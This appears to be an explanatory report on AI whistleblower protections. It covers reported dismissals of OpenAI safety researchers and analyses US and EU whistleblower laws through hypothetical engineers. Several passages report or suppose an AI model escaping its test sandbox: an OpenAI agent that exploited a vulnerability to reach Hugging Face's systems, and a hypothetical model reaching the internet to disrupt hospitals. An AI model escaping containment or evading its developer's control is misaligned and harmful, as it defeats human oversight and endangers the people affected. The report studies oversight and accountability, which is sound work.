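Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees whose names are not public warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats described this exchange in a letter to Altman, citing the New York Times. The lawmakers added that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

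If this account is accurate, the two employees did what most company policies recommend. They gave people with the power to act a timely warning about the kind of failure that later happened. Better monitoring might not have stopped the attack, and executives at a large company hear many warnings that come to nothing. But the warning and the reply would probably have remained unknown if the attack had not led reporters to look for its causes.

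### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Each of the three gives a different account of the reason:

| | Work at OpenAI | What OpenAI objected to, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
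| Korbak | Studied how to monitor models' reasoning; technical contact for METR during its investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that were still changing |
| Wang | Helped lead work on safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that a model is safe | Her access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |
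| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment; worked with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people supported the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Korbak wrote on social media that a guard had taken his badge and walked him out. He said that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni's account of what he heard comes from Koch and two co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers and take the researchers' side.

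On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story about a new model design that would be harder to monitor, and say the leak hurt their own work. They also mention rumours about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to avoid making its models any harder to monitor, and to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

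OpenAI responded the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. The company's statement, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes, said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. It has not publicly described what the three shared or with whom.

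*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could help an attacker, so if the report is right, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to care who saw them.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI hadn't approved Signal but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026)). The use of disappearing messages doesn't show that the researchers had something to hide, since people who worry about security often use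 them too. But if the messages are gone, the researchers can't use them to show that they shared nothing confidential.

It isn't clear that the three were whistleblowers. They say in their defence that they were doing their jobs with the company's knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of reporting the company to someone. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A retaliation claim based on their contacts with such groups may therefore be weak, even if the researchers' account is entirely true.

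### Official inquiries and what changed

Some members of Congress call the dismissed researchers whistleblowers. Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the researchers had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. But a company isn't obliged to answer a letter from individual lawmakers.

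Two government bodies with more power were already investigating OpenAI. California's attorney general issued a subpoena around the time of the dismissals, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation covering both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nolan, both inquiries concern the safety and security of AI systems, not how OpenAI treated its researchers. Investigators could still find records relevant to that treatment, since Korbak and Balesni worked on one of the incidents that prompted the scrutiny.

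The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, and the other evaluators it signed up in November included Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. Apollo's list of approved contacts partly meets the researchers' request for clear rules, and should at least protect the employees on it from Korbak's problem.

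### Why motive is so hard to prove

Aschenbrenner, the safety executive and the three researchers had all raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders, and OpenAI said it dismissed each of them for misconduct. A company would cite misconduct whether it had found some or was looking for a pretext, so OpenAI's explanation doesn't show which happened here, although the pattern looks suspicious.

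The timing is also weak evidence. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter that asked why it had limited the data it gave METR and the safety group Redwood Research, and cited one of Korbak's public posts. Korbak lost his job three weeks later. The letter might have annoyed someone at OpenAI, but Korbak was so involved in the investigation that he would have lost his job soon after some awkward event on almost any date.

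A better test is how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing. The researchers' case would look strong if many employees had used Signal for work that summer and only those who talked to safety groups lost their jobs. It would look much weaker if OpenAI had also dismissed people who used Signal to talk to investors or suppliers. The researchers say their conduct was normal until the month they left. Records that only OpenAI has could confirm or refute this, but the company could answer Casar's published questions without releasing them.

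Both sides may also be partly right. An employee can break a rule, and the company can enforce it because her contacts with outsiders have become inconvenient. Safety staff are especially vulnerable to this because they handle some of the company's most sensitive information and have professional reasons to discuss it with people elsewhere. If the rule about such conversations is vague, managers can use it to justify dismissing almost anyone who does the job well.

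### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was clear, and that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups "could be next". Korbak and others say their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They know those colleagues well, but they also have an interest in the public believing this claim, and nobody has measured whether employees have become less willing to speak.

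The worry predates these dismissals. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research about risks. Yet Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees who later signed a petition to slow the development of frontier AI. Employees were evidently willing to disagree with the company in a large group, but that is much safer than reporting a missing test that only you know about.

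Employees may be more frightened by not knowing what could get them fired than by a strict rule. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed someone for sending a named document to a competitor, most employees would have known they were safe. Because OpenAI gave no details, an employee who talks to METR for good reasons has to guess whether she is at risk.

OpenAI could look for signs of such fear by comparing the number of safety reports it received before and after October.

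## Which warnings does general whistleblower law protect, and what can contracts forbid?

OpenAI has said little about why it dismissed three safety researchers, and US law generally doesn't require an employer to say more. Most American jobs are "at will," meaning the employer can end them at any time, with or without a good reason. A dismissed employee who wants to sue has to find a specific law that the dismissal broke.

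Whistleblower laws are one group of exceptions. No federal statute covers private-sector whistleblowers in general, and the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of laws. Congress has protected workers in particular industries, such as railways, aviation, food and nuclear power, and states have their own statutes, which vary widely.

Where no whistleblower statute applies, judge-made rules may still protect an employee. According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), 44 states recognise a "public policy exception", under which an employer can't dismiss someone for a reason that offends a clear public policy. But courts have required whistleblowers to point to a specific statute that somebody violated. Rulings are also hard to predict, so the exception gives little assurance to an employee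 deciding whether to risk her job.

### What a dismissed whistleblower has to prove

Trevor Murray researched mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. Federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a very strong review, then recommended removing him, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012. Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse.

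As the US Supreme Court recounts in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), he had to convince a jury of four things:

1. He had made a report of a kind that the act protects.
2. UBS knew about it.
3. UBS then harmed him, in this case by dismissing him.
4. The report was a contributing factor in the dismissal.

Murray had to show that each of these was more likely than not to be true. UBS could still win by proving that it would have dismissed him anyway, but it needed "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard. UBS attributed the dismissal to a $2 billion trading loss and a weak market. The jury sided with Murray and recommended an award of nearly $1 million.

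The requirement that the employer knew who made the report can be a problem for people who use anonymous hotlines. If an engineer anonymously reports a missing test and loses her job a month later, the company can say it didn't know she made the report. California's general whistleblower law reduces this problem by also covering employees whom the company suspects of reporting.

UBS argued on appeal that Murray had not shown any hostility on his supervisor's part. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he didn't need to. An employer breaks the law if it treats someone worse because of a protected report, even if it bears whistleblowers no hostility. It can defend itself by showing that it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. In a case like the OpenAI dismissals, the company would have to produce evidence that outsiders lack, about how it treated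 other people who broke the same rule. But it would have to do so only if the dismissed employee had made a protected report.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit again threw out the verdict in Murray's favor because the trial judge had defined a contributing factor too loosely, as anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The report must actually have helped to cause the dismissal. If a company decides to dismiss someone for poor work and then asks its lawyers whether her earlier report makes that risky, the report has affected the process without helping to cause the dismissal.

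Courts in ten other circuits, including the one that covers California, have used the looser wording, but the Second Circuit noted that none of those decisions considered whether that wording was suitable for a jury. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). Murray had won at trial and in the Supreme Court but still had no final judgment almost 14 years after his dismissal.

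### When a safety warning is also about fraud

Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of certain frauds and of violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. An AI employee who warns that the public is in danger is covered only if she reasonably believes that her company is also deceiving somebody, most obviously its investors.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported, so the act now covers its staff. If Anthropic told investors that it had run every promised test, an employee who found that it hadn't could report a possible fraud. Her position would be much weaker if the company had promised nothing. Wilson and colleagues point out that a developer that made no public safety commitments could build very dangerous models without misleading any investor.

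The act may also protect some people who don't work for listed companies. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that it protects employees of a listed company's private contractors (SCOTUSblog, *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, 2014). The whistleblowers worked for firms that advised mutual funds, which often have few or no employees. SCOTUSblog's *Coverage of SOX whistleblower protection is no longer Up in the Air* reports that the dissenting justices worried about absurd results, such as a federal lawsuit by a babysitter whom a Walmart employee had fired.

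The majority mentioned possible limits but did not adopt any. According to Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies’ Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014), one limit would count a contract only if the work lasted a significant time. Another would require the report to concern the contractor's work for the listed company.

*Lawson* might protect METR's staff at Anthropic, although METR takes no payment for its assessments and a court might not consider it a contractor. Even if it did, the ruling would mainly stop METR from punishing its own employees. They probably have more to fear from Anthropic, which could end METR's access without dismissing anyone.

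The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers better remedies than Sarbanes-Oxley for employees who report securities violations. An employee has more time to sue, can recover twice her lost pay, and can go straight to federal court, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley requires her to complain to the Labor Department first and wait up to 180 days for a decision. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protections apply only to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had told only senior managers that his supervisor was eliminating internal controls, so he couldn't sue under the act.

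An engineer who first raises a concern with her manager, as most company policies recommend, may therefore lose her job before she qualifies for Dodd-Frank protection. She could fall back on Sarbanes-Oxley at a listed company, but at an unlisted one she might have neither protection. Vanatko (2018), in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, cites SEC data showing that about 80 percent of people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2016 had reported internally first. Commentators expected the ruling to push more people straight to the SEC. Companies that had wanted a narrow reading of the law would then lose the chance to fix problems quietly.

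### Dangers that break no law

The Institute for Law & AI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for frontier AI staff, because most of them work in California. The section forbids retaliation against an employee who reports a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, the employee can report to a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation, but the violation doesn't have to concern investors.

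In 2023, the California Supreme Court held that the section also protects an employee who complains about a violation to someone who already knows about it. That would help the engineer if she reported the missing weapons test to the manager who had falsely marked it as done.

But the employee must be reporting a violation of law. The main exception is for reports about employees' own safety. A workplace notice from CSUDH, a California state university, lists unsafe working conditions alongside violations of law. An engineer who reports a blocked fire exit at the office therefore has clearer protection than one who reports that a model could help kill thousands of people outside the company.

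The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company whose internal tests show that a model is extremely effective at helping to make biological weapons once somebody gets around its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee tells the government. Section 1102.5 wouldn't protect her unless the release broke some law. Most state laws that cover private companies have a similar gap.

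New York closed much of this gap in January 2022. The earlier version of the law, published by Bond, Schoeneck & King in *Old Labor Law Section 740*, protected most reports only if the employer had actually broken a law and the violation had created a danger to the public. The current version, published by the New York State Senate in *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, requires only that the employee reasonably believe either that the employer is breaking a law or that its conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and individual contractors, and protects people who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity.

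Under New York's law, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem before telling the government. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence or that her supervisor already knows and won't act. The employer's defence is also easier than in Murray's case, because the statute requires only that the employer acted on other grounds and doesn't mention clear and convincing evidence.

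"Substantial and specific" can also be a difficult standard to meet. Federal courts applying the same phrase to civil servants look at how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, and they reject speculative dangers. The employee in the Institute for Law & AI's example has a strong case because she has seen an alarming test result. The engineer with the missing test has no such evidence and the model may be safe, so a court might decide that she had found a gap in the paperwork rather than a specific danger. A law that protects reports of violations may help her more than one that protects reports of dangers.

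The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers civil servants, has protected warnings about public danger since 1989. Under it, a scientist who tests models for the Commerce Department could report a danger even if no developer had broken a law, but one who ran the same test at a developer in California might have no protection.

A separate federal law extends the danger standard to employees of government contractors and could cover staff at several developers. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The law doesn't expressly require the danger to come from work under the contract, but a court might infer that requirement. An engineer who has never worked on a government project would therefore take a considerable risk by relying on the law.

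| Law | Whose job it protects | What the report must be about | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal civil servants | Violations, serious mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger | Almost anyone, unless the information is legally secret |
| Federal contractor law | Employees of government contractors | Wrongdoing related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger | Congress, inspectors general, certain other officials and managers |
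| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Certain frauds and violations of SEC rules | Managers, federal agencies, Congress |
| Dodd-Frank | People who have reported to the SEC | Securities violations | The SEC |
| California section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any law or regulation | Government, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| New York section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors and public bodies |

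### How a safety law strengthens an older one

Each time a legislature makes something illegal for AI developers, section 1102.5 protects more of their employees' warnings, even though it doesn't mention AI. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks, so skipping a promised test can now violate a state statute. Section 1102.5 would protect the engineer for reporting the skipped test to California's attorney general even if SB 53 had no whistleblower provisions.

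The company's published claim that it had completed its testing would also help her. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so she might have reasonable cause to report a violation even at a developer too small for SB 53 to cover.

This protection still depends on what a company has promised. A developer that said only that it "may consider" a test doesn't clearly break its framework by skipping it. Employees of the company with the vaguest framework therefore have the weakest protection, although they may have the most to report. A company can also reduce its staff's protection by weakening its framework, without changing its whistleblower policy.

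If Congress preempted California's safety rules without replacing them, many reports would lose protection under section 1102.5 because they would no longer concern a violation of law. California employees would keep their protection if Congress replaced SB 53 with similar federal duties, since section 1102.5 also covers federal violations.

### What an employment contract can forbid

Even an employee with a good retaliation claim may have signed a contract that seems to forbid reporting the concern. US courts usually let adults sign away their rights unless that would violate an important public policy. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee can't be sure in advance that a court will refuse.

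An unenforceable agreement can therefore still keep people quiet, without the company going to court, if they believe it binds them. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee from an anonymous survey who believed that reporting to the government "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". One answer can't show how common this belief is, and the belief is probably mistaken when the report is about illegal conduct.

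California limits such contracts in several ways. Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting violations to the government. The Institute for Law & AI warns that similar wording in SB 53 likely wouldn't cover an individually negotiated NDA, since such an NDA might not reflect a broader company policy. California employers also can't make staff waive the right to discuss their working conditions, but FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that this right doesn't extend to revealing proprietary information or trade secrets. Another state law requires many non-disparagement agreements to make an exception for discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. These rules give little help to an employee who wants to criticise something dangerous but legal.

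A non-disparagement agreement can be broader than an NDA because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts. Few people would accept one for nothing, so companies usually offer severance pay in return. Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned. No court has ruled on whether those terms were enforceable.

A company whose shares don't trade publicly has subtler leverage over former employees, because it can often decide when they may sell their shares. It could leave a critic unable to sell shares worth millions on paper. Once a company is listed and any waiting period has passed, former employees can usually sell without its help.

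Employers can also require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator. The employee then gives up a public trial and a jury, and usually has very little chance to appeal. California tried to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court blocked the law in 2023. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids employers from requiring arbitration of retaliation claims under that act, but courts have allowed it for Dodd-Frank claims. An employee who sues under both acts could have to present much the same facts to a judge and an arbitrator.

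Arbitration also affects what the public learns. If the engineer sued in open court, her lawyers could obtain the release checklist and might make it public. In arbitration, she might win and get her pay back without the public ever hearing about the test.

### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint about OpenAI

The strongest general limit on these contracts is SEC Rule 21F-17. It forbids hindering anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act on a contract's wording alone, even if the company has never used it against anyone.

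Two cases from September 2023 resemble OpenAI's. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million after requiring staff to sign confidentiality agreements with no exception for whistleblowers. To collect deferred pay, departing employees also had to state that they had filed no complaints with any government agency. Monolith Resources, an energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements required departing employees to give up any whistleblower award. Monolith was privately held, so private ownership doesn't exempt a developer from the rule.

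In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that their agreements broke the rule. According to Wilson and colleagues, they alleged that the company imposed onerous non-disparagement clauses, made them waive the payments Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required them to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. If the agreements said what the employees alleged, at least the waiver looks very much like Monolith's. Wilson and colleagues described the complaint as unresolved in June 2025, and AIWI found no public record of a response from the SEC.

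Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, its effect would have been limited. Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about securities violations, so a contract could comply with it and still forbid an employee to warn a health agency about a dangerous model, unless another law allowed her to. The complaint's supporters also had to report that a company might get people killed indirectly, by describing broken safety promises as a fraud on investors.

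### Whether the engineer can hand over the checklist

Even if the engineer's contract permits the report, her company might accuse her of giving away a trade secret. Her main defence is the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which gives her immunity if she discloses the secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity covers criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law.

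She may not need it. Wilson and colleagues argue that a safety process might be a trade secret because rivals could copy it, while a finding that the process revealed a substantial risk might not be. It is even harder to call a skipped test a valuable secret, since a competitor gains little from knowing that nobody ran it. But the checklist might also describe how the company runs its other tests, and she may not be able to separate that information from the evidence that a test was skipped.

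The immunity also has gaps. It protects the disclosure of a secret but doesn't authorise breaking into files she had no right to open. It covers liability under trade secret law, so a company could sue for breach of contract instead, and a court would have to decide whether public policy excused her. It also may not stop a lawsuit at the start. When the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken documents to his lawyer, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused in 2016 to dismiss the case because the court hadn't yet seen evidence that he met the conditions for immunity. He also had to return the documents.

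Because the federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law, it may not cover some warnings that New York law protects. Suppose an employee there gives a state agency confidential test results that show a serious danger but no violation of law. Section 740 would forbid the company to dismiss her, but the federal immunity might not stop the company from suing her for revealing a trade secret.

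### Telling a journalist or an evaluator

An employee who goes to a journalist loses most of these protections. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's internal controls. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect them because the act doesn't list the press as a recipient. Section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and Dodd-Frank don't list it either, and the trade secret immunity doesn't apply.

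Civil servants are better protected. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions to save money, shortly after it had warned of a possible hijacking plot. The government later dismissed him for revealing sensitive information. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because an agency's regulations, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure. An AI company's employee who told a reporter about a skipped weapons test would have no comparable right.

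There are good reasons to treat the press differently. A reporter can't promise that rivals or attackers won't read the story, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that public details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. These reasons are much weaker for an outside evaluator that is bound to keep secrets and may already have access to the model. Yet the general statutes treat the evaluator much like the reporter, because it is neither a public body nor part of the company's management. The engineer could therefore lose her job for telling an evaluator such as METR something she could lawfully have told the attorney general.

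She might argue that she was using the evaluator to reach the government. The trade secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to an official made "either directly or indirectly", so it might apply if she gave METR the checklist to pass on to the attorney general. This argument would rely on a generous reading of "indirectly", and would help her only against the trade secret claim. Taking the checklist to her own lawyer, who could send it to the attorney general, would be safer, but METR might then publish its assessment without learning that the test was missing.

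## What do laws and bills written for AI whistleblowers protect?

General whistleblower law protects AI employees least when they report a danger that breaks no law. California and Illinois have passed rules partly to cover such reports, and members of Congress have proposed broader ones. The European Union has applied its existing whistleblower law to reports of violations of its AI Act.

To compare them, suppose an engineer maintains a sandbox, an isolated computer system in which her company tests new models. The company is about to test a model's hacking skills, and she has found a weakness in the sandbox that she thinks the model could use to reach the internet. She fears that an escaped model could disrupt computers at a few hospitals, injuring perhaps ten patients and causing $100 million of damage. The company has broken no law so far, and it never publicly promised that the sandbox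 would contain its models.

According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems had broken out of its test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

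| | California (SB 53) | Illinois AI act | Federal bill (S. 1792) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not law | August 2026, for AI Act breaches |
| Who has protection? | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | The same | Current and former employees and contractors | Almost anyone with a work connection, plus helpers and relatives |
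| What can they report? | Breaches of SB 53; serious danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the act; the same kind of danger | AI-related breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; weak security | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act |
| What must they believe? | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds |
| Whom can they tell? | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The same, plus the state emergency agency | Regulators, police, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act | The company, national authorities, EU bodies; the public in limited cases |
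| Anonymity | Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel | The same | No provision | Recipients must keep names confidential; each country decides whether to accept anonymous reports |
| Remedies | Damages, fast court orders, legal fees | None in the act itself | The job back, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Set by each country |
| Burden of proof | Company needs clear and convincing evidence once the employee shows a link | Not stated | The same as California, at least before the Labor Department | Employer must justify the harm |
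| NDAs | Cannot block a protected report | The same | Cannot waive these rights | Cannot block a protected report |
| Forced arbitration | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Banned | Banned |

### California's covered employees

In March 2025, California's SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the rules on safety frameworks were added later. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its new protection to "covered employees", whose job includes "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, and a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes harm.

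Nobody knows exactly how many people this covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only the safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. The sandbox engineer probably qualifies because her job is to keep models contained, but a colleague who trains the model and happens to notice the same weakness might not.

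Covered status matters much less when someone has broken the law, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation. Because of SB 53, this protection now covers employees who report that their company misled the public about its safety framework, failed to report an incident or left required information out of a transparency report. LawAI considers this SB 53's major success.

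The sandbox engineer has no violation to report, so SB 53 protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Ten injured patients and $100 million fall well short, so SB 53 would not protect her warning. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would also fall short.

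The threshold applies to the loss that could occur, not the expected loss. Suppose the engineer instead saw a 2 percent chance that an escape would cause $2 billion of damage, and otherwise expected no harm. The expected loss would be only $40 million, but she could argue that there was a material risk of losing more than $1 billion. Her warning might have more protection than one about a near-certain loss of $100 million. She would have to know the statute well to realise this, and the statute doesn't specify how likely a risk has to be before it is material.

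SB 53 also covers only certain kinds of danger. The model must help to make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal group directed a model to shut down a power grid, the attack could kill thousands of people and still not count as a catastrophic risk. Harms that build up across many separate incidents don't count either.

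Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" fairly describes the protection for people like the sandbox engineer, but it is too harsh for the engineer with the missing test, who can report a violation of SB 53 whatever her job title.

Although specialists are the most likely to judge a risk correctly, limiting danger reports to them excludes people outside the safety team who also see dangers. It also makes anonymous reporters easier to identify, because the company has fewer people to suspect.

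### How California handles a report

The law requires more of an internal channel than most companies had previously promised. A large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously and must send them monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. For example, if an employee warned about a leaky sandbox and an executive answered that testing had to move fast, the directors should see both the warning and the answer.

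The law requires the reporting channel to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the word, so LawAI worries that a company could put its own lawyers in charge of the channel. The law also doesn't prohibit a company from trying to identify the person who reported.

SB 53 lets an employee use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but it protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who honestly passes on a poorly supported rumour could therefore use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismisses her.

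The law exempts reports to the attorney general from public records requests, but it doesn't guarantee anonymity to the people who make them. It also allows people to tell a "federal authority" about danger, though that phrase may not include members of Congress.

Contracts, including individually negotiated NDAs, can't stop a covered employee from making these reports, because the enacted text lists contracts alongside rules and policies. The text doesn't mention arbitration, so an employee who agreed to arbitrate disputes might still have to arbitrate her retaliation claim in private.

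A covered employee who does get to court has some strong advantages. The burden of proof favours her, as it did Trevor Murray in his suit against UBS. She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and must show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge has to consider whether her treatment would frighten colleagues into silence, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. A quick order could be very valuable, given how long Murray's case took.

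A developer would worry more about the employee's lawsuit than about the state's own penalty, which is much weaker. According to LawAI, California can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections, which is 0.002 percent of $500 million in revenue.

A protected report may also achieve little. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The office could pass a warning about a catastrophic danger to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but might be unable to stop the test.

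From January 2027, the attorney general must report each year on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed, without identifying anyone. These reports should provide the first official figures on the law's use, but they will leave out concerns that employees raised only inside their companies. A low number could therefore mean that internal channels work well or that people are afraid to use the law.

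### Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of California's whistleblower section, including the narrow definition of a covered employee and the threshold for catastrophe. It also lets the state's emergency management agency receive reports. But its danger clause applies only to frontier models, while California's covers any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. The Illinois clause wouldn't apply if the sandbox held a smaller experimental model, however dangerous.

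Illinois's AI act leaves out most of the help that California gives employees who sue. It has no rule on the burden of proof and no provision for fast court orders or legal fees, and it expressly creates no private right to sue. However, BillTrack50 reports that the act also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports that a developer violated the AI act. Employees can sue under that general law.

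Whistleblowers will have fewer violations to report when the Illinois act first takes effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to follow a safety framework until January 2028. A company that skips a promised test in 2027 may not violate the act unless it also makes a misleading statement about the test.

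The general law protects the sandbox engineer better than the one written for AI. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law, and it sets no threshold of 50 casualties. An employee in Illinois who read only the AI act might wrongly conclude that she had no protection.

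New York has no special whistleblower rules for frontier AI. An earlier version of its RAISE Act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 removed these protections, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says lawmakers had already dropped them in an earlier amendment to the bill.

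This hurt New York employees less than one might expect, because section 740, the state's general whistleblower law, would probably protect the sandbox engineer once she had given her company a chance to fix the problem. But New York employees lack the anonymous reporting channel that California guarantees, with its monthly updates and reports to directors.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

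The broadest American proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate referred it to the committee that handles labour issues.

The U.S. Senate bill would apply to any business, not just frontier developers, when someone it pays for work reports a problem with AI. Both an engineer at OpenAI and a hospital employee who thought a diagnostic system was endangering patients could use it.

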